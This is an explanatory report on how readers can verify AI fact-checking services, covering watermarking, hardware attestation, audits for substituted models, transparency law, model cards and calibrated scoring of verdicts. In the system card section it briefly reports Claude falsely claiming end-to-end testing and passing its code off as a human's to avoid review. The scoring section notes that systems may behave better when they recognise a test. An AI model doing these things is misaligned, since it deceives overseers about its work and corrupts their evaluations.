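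A watermark is in the words themselves. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, and it normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarked model instead picks using a secret key and the few preceding words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can test whether the word choices match the key's pattern more often than expected by chance. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

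Short verdicts are hard to watermark because a short text offers few word choices. A short factual text offers even fewer, since a fact-checker cannot swap one police officer's name for another. Experts and AI companies had discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, below which watermarking affects quality (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*), and most verdicts that people pass on are shorter than that.

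Editing weakens the mark too. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked ones. At these rates, finding the mark multiplies the odds that OpenAI's model was involved by 80 (0.80 ÷ 0.01), and not finding it divides the odds by about five (0.99 ÷ 0.20). Once a quarter of the words have changed, the detector misses 83% of marked passages, so failing to find the mark is only very weak evidence that OpenAI's model wasn't involved.

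Even a clear detection shows only that a model from one company probably had some part in the text. If two rival fact-checking services both use Claude, their verdicts have the same watermark. Ordinary readers also can't run the test, because Anthropic currently offers its detector only to selected organisations, including media companies and fact-checkers. On some older Claude models, the watermark is unreliable if the operator changes the settings that control randomness, which an operator might well do to get more consistent verdicts.

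For short verdicts, the best solution is for the service to print the record number and a short web address after the verdict, so that a reader who sees a screenshot can look up the record. People can still crop these out, but then the reader at least knows that the source is missing.

### Proving which model ran

The weakest line in the record above is the model's name. The operator signed it, which proves only that the operator said it.

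If the weights are public, the developer can sign the model files. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A service that downloads the files can then confirm that it has the developer's untampered model. The service's readers still can't confirm that this model produced a given verdict, because the service can keep the signed files on its disk and run a cheaper model.

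Hardware attestation gives more direct evidence of which model ran. Manufacturers put a private key in some processors. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and that software can hash the model weights. The processor signs the hashes, and readers can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key. If the approved software also signs each output, a reader can connect a verdict to the weights that produced it.

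Attestation requires running the model in a protected mode, which slows it only modestly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that most typical language model queries slowed by less than 7%. The security is more doubtful. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) describes a device, built for under $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract keys that let them fake attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a distant hacker lacks, but here the person who might cheat is the operator, who may own the machine. Attestation is more convincing when the operator rents the hardware from a cloud company that has no reason to help the operator cheat.

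A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader verify that a computation was done correctly without trusting the chip or seeing the private data that went into it. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights, and each output comes with a proof that those weights produced it from the stated input. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a method that could generate such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof size of less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, 12,000 verdicts would need 3,000 hours of computing. Newer methods may be faster, but the largest models are many times bigger than the one tested.

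None of these proofs covers what the system read. A model can run exactly as promised on search results that omit the decisive article, so the record also needs a hash of the evidence.

### Catching a substituted model

Most services today offer no such proof, so outsiders have to infer the model from its answers. This matters because a company that hosts other people's models can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper one while charging for the model the customer chose.

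Gao, Liang and Guestrin gave the problem a standard form in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and asks whether the two sets could have come from the same source. If they did, an answer from the API should resemble an answer from the trusted copy as closely as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test measures the gap as

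MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ are answers from the API, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy, and *k* is the similarity of two answers, for example the number of positions at which they match. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of changes to the model with a median power of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints, each of them one model offered by one host, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

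That did not prove that any host was cheating, because a host might have compressed the weights to save memory or used different settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced another approach, which ranks an API's answer among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the models are the same, the answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The paper also cites research showing that a host can escape detection by substituting models at random, or by spotting the test questions and answering those with the right model.

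*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with partial substitution and innocent differences together. It measures how surprising each word of an answer would be to the model that the host claims to be running. For an answer of *L* tokens, the score is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is the surprise of the token at position *t*, *H*ₜ is the average surprise the claimed model would expect there, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. A score near zero means that the answer is typical of the model. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

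On 26 apparently honest endpoints serving two open models, *API-TAIL*'s false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When the researchers replaced 10% of the answers with another model's, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest differences, never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests. But *API-TAIL* has a serious weakness. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform, and the test never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

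Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used a few minutes of graphics processor time. A fact-checking service that rents an open model could audit its supplier every week for under $9 a year in API charges.

Full Fact could not have used the *API-TAIL* method on ChatGPT or Gemini, because it requires the model's weights, which OpenAI and Google do not publish. Gao and colleagues' method needs only samples, so an outsider could use it to check whether a closed model's answers had changed since last month, but not to identify which version was running in either month. The public mostly has to rely on what the company says about which version is running.

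### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detection available. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face the lower of the two.

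A voluntary code of practice gives providers a recognised way to comply. Tech Policy Press explained that no single technique meets all of the law's requirements, so the code calls for several layers, including signed metadata and watermarks. The European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, providers have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies.

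Anyone who uses AI to publish text that informs people about matters of public interest has a separate duty to tell readers that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the substance and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that the review must include checking the facts, and that a review by another AI system does not count. The name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find.

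A website that publishes fact-checks straight from a model must label them as AI-generated. If an editor properly checks each one, the site can drop the label. The publisher is then responsible for the verdict, but readers may never learn that an AI system wrote it. A chatbot's reply to one user does not count as published, so the labelling duty does not apply, although the provider must still mark the text. A one-word verdict such as "False" seems to be exempt from marking too, because the guidelines exclude very short outputs.

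The guidelines also say that the marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and that providers need not keep a full history of where the content came from. If a provider complies with Article 50, readers can therefore learn that a machine probably wrote a verdict, but they may not learn which operator or configuration to hold responsible for it.

### Authentic and wrong

Sometimes provenance does settle the question. The dispute over the Ryanair picture was about where it came from, so a fact-checker could have relied on a credential from the image generator that made it, if the picture had still carried one.

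Proving where a claim came from usually doesn't establish whether it is true. *The Agent Record* forbids anyone to present its seals as confirmation that the contents are true, since a seal shows only that nobody has changed them. ChatGPT, for example, said that a video game clip showed Israel's missile defences. OpenAI could have signed, timestamped and logged that answer, with a zero-knowledge proof of the exact model that produced it, and every check would have succeeded even though the answer was wrong.

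## Stating in advance what the system can judge

A doctor's credentials show which questions the doctor is competent to answer, so a patient with a rash can choose a dermatologist over a heart surgeon. A signed verdict from an AI system doesn't show readers what the system is competent to judge. For most systems, the closest equivalent to credentials is a model card, a document in which the developer states the model's intended uses, test results and limits.

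Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release a card of one or two pages with each model. It would have nine sections:

- **Model details:** who developed the model, when, which version it is and where to send questions.
- **Intended use:** the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
- **Factors:** conditions that might affect performance, such as a person's age or the quality of a camera.
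- **Metrics:** how the developer measured performance, and why in that way.
- **Evaluation data:** what the developer tested the model on.
- **Training data:** what the model learned from, as far as the developer can disclose it.
- **Quantitative analyses:** test results for each factor, and for combinations of factors.
- **Ethical considerations:** risks, possible harms and what the developer did about them.
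- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. One is for a program that scores online comments for toxicity. It rules out using the program for fully automated moderation or for judging particular people. It also compares two versions, the first of which did poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The other card, for a smile detector, gives error rates by age and sex. The detector is wrong unusually often when it labels an older man as smiling. A good model card can be more informative than a credential such as a doctor's diploma, which doesn't list the conditions the doctor tends to misdiagnose.

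### From two pages to three hundred

Most AI products contain more than a model, so *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed system cards to explain a system's components and how they interact. Meta (2022) published one for the ranking of Instagram feeds, but warned that such systems change constantly and their cards need continuous updates. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covered monitoring and usage policies as well as the model. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the terms "model card" and "system card" now overlap in practice.

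These documents have become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, has more than 300 pages. People use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so there is far more to test than for a smile detector. Much of the card covers whether the model is safe to release, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. About eleven pages on honesty and hallucinations are more relevant to a fact-checking service, because they cover factual errors and questions with false premises. But no heading in the table of contents mentions fact-checking. The service would still have to find out how often the model is wrong about the claims its own readers send in.

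### What developers leave out

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. About 43% of the models had cards, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used an automated keyword search to identify which sections the 32,111 cards included.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
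|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they had trained a model than how well it worked. A model-building tool appeared to have written the environmental impact section in 542 of the 639 model cards that had one. Developers might publish error rates more often if their testing software wrote the results into the card.

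Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads rose by 29% among the 16 models in the second batch, with no significant change in a comparison group. Among the 26 models in the first batch, they rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads. More downloads also would not show that people had chosen models better suited to their needs.

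*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and a model's popularity did not predict how much its card covered. Many safety sections gave general disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how the model was tested or when it failed. A fact-checker's equivalent, "may make mistakes", is true of every source, so it doesn't help readers choose between them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of a sample of 100 cards covered out-of-scope uses.

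Large companies also leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average was 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same and several others became stricter. Some companies did, however, withdraw information they had previously disclosed.

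All 13 companies explained which uses they permit and prohibit, but a company may allow people to ask its chatbot about subjects on which the chatbot is often wrong. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This matters for fact-checking because a model trained on published fact-checks will do well on a test made from them, even if it judges new claims poorly.

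### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is separate from the code on marking AI output, includes a standard form for this. Developers don't have to publish the form. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code must also maintain a safety framework, a policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. They must send the EU's AI Office each update to the framework (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*).

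California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing one, the developer must publish the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also publish a safety framework. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar.

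None of these laws requires a developer to publish how often its model is wrong about a given subject, such as medicine or photographs. A small company that runs a fact-checking service on a rented model would normally have no duties under them. The laws seem to have some effect on the largest developers. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found that five of them published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached, though the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

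A duty to justify changes can still leave readers unaware of what changed. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks with the developers' own accounts of the revisions. Developers failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one. On the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI system did most of the initial classification, with Zhu settling the doubtful cases. Zhu proposes making developers list every change, a requirement that would suit a verdict service just as well.

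### Why a card is a weak credential

A model card is more like a CV than a doctor's credentials, which come from other experts. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and also wants people to use the model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

Developers can still be candid about behavior that makes their products look bad. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes one case in which Claude falsely said it had tested its work end to end, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

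Favorable results are harder to check. The Norwegian research institute Simula found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal tools or on settings unavailable through the public API. Simula added that such practices are common across the industry. Contract terms can also hinder checking. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models through an API and found that six had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. A longer card would not solve this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that complete documentation does not show that the underlying test was rigorous.

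Cards also usually describe a model, while readers see verdicts from a service. In the earlier example, a better search tool made the service much more accurate, but Model B's card would have stayed the same. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported that only four agents in an index of AI agents had their own system cards. Leon Staufer, who led the latest update of the index, said behaviour critical to safety comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its model.

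Even the model version that a card describes is often unclear. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its figures came from other versions. No company gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the tested version. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not identify which of the dated versions available through the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, OpenAI tested. None of the seven companies with chatbots disclosed which dated version its chatbot was running, so Full Fact could not have looked it up.

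A professional body can restrict what a doctor does when the doctor's mistakes come to light, but developers rarely revise a card in response to errors that users find in the model's answers. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a detailed change log, but nearly all the entries from its first two weeks correct the document. One changes a risk rating from "low" to "very low" to match another section. The only recorded change to the system concerned a safeguard. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Most companies also keep release notes, but Abraham and Bucknall found that fewer than half documented changes in how existing versions behave.

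### A card for a fact-checking service

Documenting a whole service has precedents. Hugging Face's survey of documentation formats includes FactSheets, a 2019 proposal for describing an AI service's intended use, performance, safety and security. In 2022 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began publishing "AI Service Cards", starting with services for matching faces, reading identity documents and transcribing speech.

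Here is what the fact-checking service from the earlier examples might publish. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Service | Example Checks, configuration No. 14, running Model B |
| Scope | Claims in English about public statistics, British politics and health; photographs |
| Claims it declines | Predictions, opinions, criminal accusations against private individuals, combat footage |
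| Test | 2,500 claims from November 2026, which the system received before anyone had published a fact-check of them; a university chose the claims and established the answers |
| Share declined | 500 of the 2,500 claims |
| Known weakness | Often accepts altered screenshots as genuine |
| Change log | 1 October, No. 13: new search tool. 1 December, No. 14: stopped judging combat footage after accepting three video game clips as real |
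| Corrections | Email and postal address; first reply within two working days |
| Responsible operator | Example Checks Ltd, with the name of its editor |

The card would also give error rates by topic, with a range to allow for the luck of the sample.

| Topic | Claims judged | Wrong | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statistics | 800 | 16 | 2% | 1–3% |
| Politics | 600 | 24 | 4% | 3–6% |
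| Health | 400 | 24 | 6% | 4–9% |
| Photographs | 200 | 36 | 18% | 13–24% |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 4–6% |

Someone who asked about the Ryanair window and saw only the overall figure would expect the service to be wrong one time in 20, but it is wrong about photographs nearly one time in five. The operator might reasonably stop judging photographs, which would cut the overall error rate to 64 in 1,800, or 3.6%. But an operator can make almost any error rate look good by declining the hard claims, so the card also needs to show the share of claims declined.

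Readers need separate error rates for "true" and "false" verdicts as well. Suppose people mostly ask about suspicious claims, so 900 of every 1,000 are false, and the system misjudges 5% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It will then label 860 claims false and be wrong about five of them, or 0.6%. It will label 140 claims true and be wrong about 45, or 32%. A reader told only that the service is 95% accurate would trust its "true" verdicts far too much.

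These are test results, so the service would still have to measure its accuracy in ordinary use. It should publish the card before issuing any verdicts under it. Otherwise, after a mistake about a photograph, the operator could claim that the system was never meant to judge photographs. The service could also enter the card in the same public log.

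## Scoring verdicts to build a track record

Once a fact-checking service is answering readers, somebody has to score its verdicts so that later readers can judge how likely a new verdict is to be right. Most of the work is establishing which past verdicts were right, since the arithmetic is easy.

### Who decides what was true

Later events can show whether some verdicts were right. If a service says that a minister will be out of office by June, anyone can check in July. This method doesn't rely on anyone's opinion, but it is slow, and there are many verdicts that events never settle.

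A track record that leaves out unresolved claims can badly misstate a service's accuracy. Suppose a service gives 1,000 verdicts in a month, and within a year people have established the truth about 600 of the claims. If the service was right about 570 of those, it can advertise 95% accuracy. But the 400 unresolved claims were probably harder. If it was right about 300 of them, its real accuracy is 87%. From the published figures alone, it could be anything from 57% to 97%.

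The bias can also favour one answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined sets of past questions used to test AI forecasters. One set contained only questions resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could not have resolved to "no" before 2036, so its presence in the set showed that the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of that set and 10% of another had this flaw. Fact-checks can be lopsided in the same way. One bank statement can overturn the verdict that a minister took no bribes, but no document can confirm it. A service that scored only its resolved verdicts would appear to be wrong about every claim of this kind.

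Experts can judge the verdicts that later events don't settle. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten unpublished research problems in mathematics. About 30 expert referees graded the proofs double blind, scoring correctness separately from exposition and attribution. They had a week for about 50 proofs, so a service that issues 1,000 verdicts a month could have only a sample reviewed this way.

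Experts also make mistakes. If a system is right with probability *a*, and the experts misjudge a fraction *e* of its verdicts at random, its measured accuracy will be

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With *a* at 95% and *e* at 5%, the system appears to be right only 90.5% of the time. If the experts have read the same mistaken article as the system, it instead looks more accurate than it is.

Comparing the system's verdicts with those of an established fact-checker takes less work, because the answers already exist. The score then measures agreement with that fact-checker, even where the fact-checker is wrong, and human fact-checkers sometimes disagree with one another. A system that searches the web may also find the published fact-check and repeat it.

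User ratings are even easier to collect, but Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, observed that on sites such as eBay many people don't leave feedback, negative feedback is hard to obtain, and some feedback is dishonest. Ratings of fact-checks have the further problem that users usually can't tell whether the answer was right. Someone who asks whether a picture is real can't usually check the answer the way an eBay buyer can check that a parcel arrived, so their rating will mostly reflect whether the answer sounded convincing or was welcome.

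A fact-checking service should probably draw a random sample of perhaps 200 verdicts from its public log each month and pay outside experts to determine whether each one is correct. Reader complaints are no substitute, because a popular article attracts more of them than an obscure one with the same mistake.

### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right, regardless of confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the example of two models that put the chance of an event at 55% and 95%. Both predict that the event will happen, but a reader would want to treat the two predictions very differently.

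Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) explains that when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them should happen. The usual measure of calibration error is the average gap between confidence and results across groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

The Brier score takes both things into account. For each verdict, let *p* be the stated probability that it is right, and let *x* be 1 if it turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. Over *N* verdicts, the score is

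Brier = (1/*N*) Σ(*p* − *x*)².

A lower score is better. The verdict "False, 93% confident" adds 0.005 to the sum if it is right and 0.865 if it is wrong. A system that always states 50% scores 0.25.

Here are four imaginary services that each judge 100 claims and get 80 right.

| Service | Stated confidence | Right | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 | 80% | 0 points | 0.160 |
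| B | 99% on all 100 | 80 | 80% | 19 points | 0.196 |
| C | 98% on 50, 62% on 50 | 49 and 31 | 80% | 0 points | 0.128 |
| D | 99% on 50, 75% on 50 | 49 and 31 | 80% | 7 points | 0.136 |

A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show readers which verdicts to doubt. C is just as accurate, and its readers know which half to rely on. D is overconfident but still scores better than A. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) warns that a forecaster that separates likely events from unlikely ones well can get a good Brier score while overstating its confidence. A service should therefore publish its calibration error as well.

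Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters, use a standard formula that shows where a Brier score comes from. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ verdicts with average confidence *p*ₖ, of which a fraction *o*ₖ were right, and *o* is the fraction right overall, then

Brier = *o*(1 − *o*) + (1/*N*) Σ*n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ*n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)².

The first term is 0.16 for all four services. The middle term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.036 for B and less than 0.009 for D. The last term is a credit for separating good verdicts from doubtful ones, which is 0.032 for both C and D.

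A service can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If a verdict has a true probability *q* of being right and the service states *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. When *q* is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90% raises it to 0.25. If only accuracy were scored, the service could claim to be certain every time without hurting its score.

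A prize for first place can still tempt forecasters to gamble. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, with either side equally likely to win the presidential election. The forecaster could pick a winner and base every other forecast on that assumption. Half the time the forecasts would fail together, but the other half they would do very well, giving the gambler a much better chance of finishing first than a careful forecaster.

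Scores also need a baseline. If 90% of the claims that readers send in are false, a useless program that answers "False, 90% confident" to every claim will be 90% accurate and perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09.

### From past verdicts to the next one

The share of a service's past verdicts that were correct is a poor estimate of its chance of being right next time if it has given only a few verdicts. A record of 90 right and 10 wrong gives a reasonable estimate of 90%, but a single correct verdict gives an estimate of 100%.

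Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system avoids this by starting from a uniform prior, which treats every possible accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *r* right verdicts and *s* wrong ones, the probability density of the true accuracy *p* is proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. This is a beta distribution, and its average is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

With 90 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones, the score is 91/102, or about 0.89. The formula in effect starts every newcomer with one right verdict and one wrong one.

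| Right | Wrong | Expected accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3–98% |
| 9 | 1 | 83% | 59–98% |
| 90 | 10 | 89% | 83–94% |
| 900 | 100 | 90% | 88–92% |

Starting a new service at 50% is harsh if most services are right 90% of the time, but the starting score hardly matters after a few hundred verdicts.

The numbers *r* and *s* need not be whole, so a verdict that turns out to be half right can add 0.5 to each. Jøsang and Ismail also let large transactions count for more than small ones, so that trivial sales do not dominate a seller's rating. A fact-checking service could weight verdicts by how many people read them, which would stop it from padding its record with easy verdicts that few people read. Records from several judges can be added together if the judges worked independently and nobody counts the same verdict twice.

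### How many verdicts a comparison needs

Suppose one service is right 90% of the time and another 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if they are equally good, each service needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

scored verdicts. A service that gives 1,000 verdicts a month would need more than three months, even if experts settled all of them, and by then the operator may have changed the model. Large differences are much easier to find. About 200 verdicts each are enough to tell 90% from 80%.

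Comparing two services takes fewer claims if both judge the same ones, because claims that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If only one service is right on just 6% of claims, about 1,200 shared claims will distinguish 90% accuracy from 92%.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If a service gives 100 verdicts about copies of one viral video, it will probably get all of them right or all of them wrong, so the 100 verdicts carry little more information than one.

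Scoring forecasts also requires a large sample. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 resolved forecasts are needed to detect an AI system whose Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's, if its forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 percentage points. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many.

Short records are also likely to make some systems look better than they are. In the spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, one AI system had an average score good enough for the top five, but it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks entrants by total score to guard against this, and the system came 41st. A verdict service could instead print the range next to the average, as in the table above, so that readers can see how uncertain an average from a short record is.

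### Separate records for separate tasks

A single figure can also combine results that should be kept separate. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system for markets in which AI agents bid for programming work. Each agent would have a separate record for each kind of task, and each entry would state how strictly the work was checked.

In an example from Chishti and colleagues, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a success rate of 92%, according to automated tests. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, at 88%, but it has also completed 30 security audits, at 85%, which human experts reviewed. A customer needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. A combined score would favour the first agent, but they would ignore the debugging and choose the second. They would do so even if the first agent had passed ten security audits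 checked by automated scanners, because a scanner can miss a flaw that an expert would find.

A fact-checking service could split its record by topic, as its card does, and note whether an official document, an expert or another fact-checker settled each verdict. Chishti and colleagues' entries also have a field for later disputes and reversals, so the service could update the score when new evidence appeared.

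Splitting a record leaves less data in each part, which makes the success rates less certain. With an 85% success rate over 30 audits, the second agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. The proposal also ranks types of checking but doesn't specify how much more an expert review should count than an automated test. Chishti and colleagues have not tried the system in a real market, and they list measuring the strength of checking as an open problem.

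### When the system changes

All of this assumes that the next verdict will come from the same system whose verdicts make up the record. When Example Checks replaced Model A with Model B in July, its accuracy fell from 90% to 80%. The operator could have handled the old record in three ways.

It could have reset the record to zero, but then readers would have had almost no basis for judging the first few hundred verdicts.

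The operator could have discounted the old verdicts. Jøsang and Ismail do this with a forgetting factor, *λ*, between 0 and 1. The operator multiplies the existing *r* and *s* by *λ* before adding each new result. With *λ* at 0.999, the record is roughly equivalent to one containing only the last 1,000 verdicts. By the end of July, after 1,000 verdicts from Model B, the estimate would have fallen to about 84%, which is closer to the true 80% than the plain average of 88.6% but still too high. A *λ* of 0.99 would have caught up within a few hundred verdicts, but the estimate would then rest on the equivalent of only 100 verdicts and would fluctuate by several points even if the model's accuracy had not changed.

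Finally, it could have rerun a fixed set of test claims on Model B before the switch. This wouldn't work with a human author, because a journalist who judged last year's claims again would remember the answers, and nobody can retest the journalist as they were five years ago. Metaculus compares models in a similar way. In spring it gave 65 forecasting bots the same prompt, which has changed little since 2024, so that differences between their scores would mostly reflect the models.

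The new model may already have been exposed to the answers. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but this date is unreliable. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, though it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Web search makes the problem worse. When they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese peace group, limiting results to pages from January to September 2024, they found a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won in October.

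A system that recognises the test may behave better than usual, or infer the answer from being asked, as with the question about Sudan. Chishti and colleagues add that agents can learn to pass a known set of tests without becoming competent at the job, and recommend generating new tasks.

An outside organisation could hold the test claims privately, retire some after each use, and replace them with claims that nobody has yet fact-checked. The operator could then give each test result less weight than a real verdict. Suppose Model B gets 400 of 500 test claims right, and each test result counts for a fifth of a real verdict. Its record starts at 80 right and 20 wrong, for an expected accuracy of 79%, and real verdicts soon outweigh the test. If Model B is much less accurate on real verdicts than on the test, the test has probably leaked, or it was too easy.

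### AI systems on forecasting leaderboards

The best records of scored AI judgements are in forecasting, where events show whether a prediction was right. ForecastBench, a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

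Metaculus has found much the same. In spring 2025, a team of its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points a question. A year later the gap was 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance on 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest gap as 0.26. In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so counting wins alone would have made a near tie look like a clear victory for the professionals.

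The leaderboards have already faced most of the problems a verdict service would face. One is that rankings based on questions that resolve early can be misleading. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary table, but by April three of them had fallen below as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). New systems must wait 50 days to appear on the main table.

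Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. In *Not So Fast*, it also objects that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Metaculus's finding of near parity does not depend on old human scores, because its professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same season.

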